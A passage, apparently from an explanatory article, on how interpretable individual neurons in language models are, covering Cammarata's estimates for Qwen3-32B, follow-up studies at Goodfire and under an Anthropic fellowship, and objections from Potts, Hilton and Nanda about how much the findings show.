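Most public interest in the essay concerned language models. In Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and around 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's response; unlike ReLU, the activation functions in these models let some negative values through. He warns that the numbers change with the cutoff for weak responses and with what counts as a single thing. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

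Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a related model and then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a second AI could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the passages that didn't activate it were random text, so even a vague description might do well. A harder test used the descriptions to imitate neurons that had been switched off. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, though only for strong responses. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

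In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done for an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what a neuron adds to a model's output. They describe a neuron in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to two otherwise unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". As in the circuits argument, the neuron makes sense only when its outgoing weights are considered. Shone and Dunlap found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

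In a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai objected to another part of the Goodfire work, the finding that a model can do without most of its neurons at any moment. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but the number still rises, from about 14,000 per step in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. A person tracing one prediction through the largest model would therefore have to consider hundreds of thousands of neurons, however readable each of them was. If one includes a part that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched, the model they tested also keeps about 18% of its active neurons, instead of 7.8%. The objection is about how easy the networks are to study and does not test the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. In the same post, inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits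 made of neurons can be both small and accurate.

### Objections to the larger claim

Several researchers thought that readers had taken too much from the essay, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thinks the essay will give those outside the field an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much.

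Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. One can name what a neuron responds to without knowing how the network combines it with thousands of others. Even in AlexNet, labeling all of layer five would take only 256 labels, while the layer has 442,368 weights. Potts's objection is a fair criticism of the essay, which Cammarata published before the technical results, but it applies less well to the studies that followed in November. Cammarata also agrees that his findings are not a full solution and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. Combinations seem to matter a good deal for facts, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

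*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a further problem with the choice of test material. One original purpose of looking inside networks was to anticipate behavior that nobody had seen yet, but descriptions that work on ordinary text may not hold for the unusual inputs that bring out such behavior. Image networks have the same weakness, since nearly all the evidence about their units comes from photographs much like the ones they trained on.
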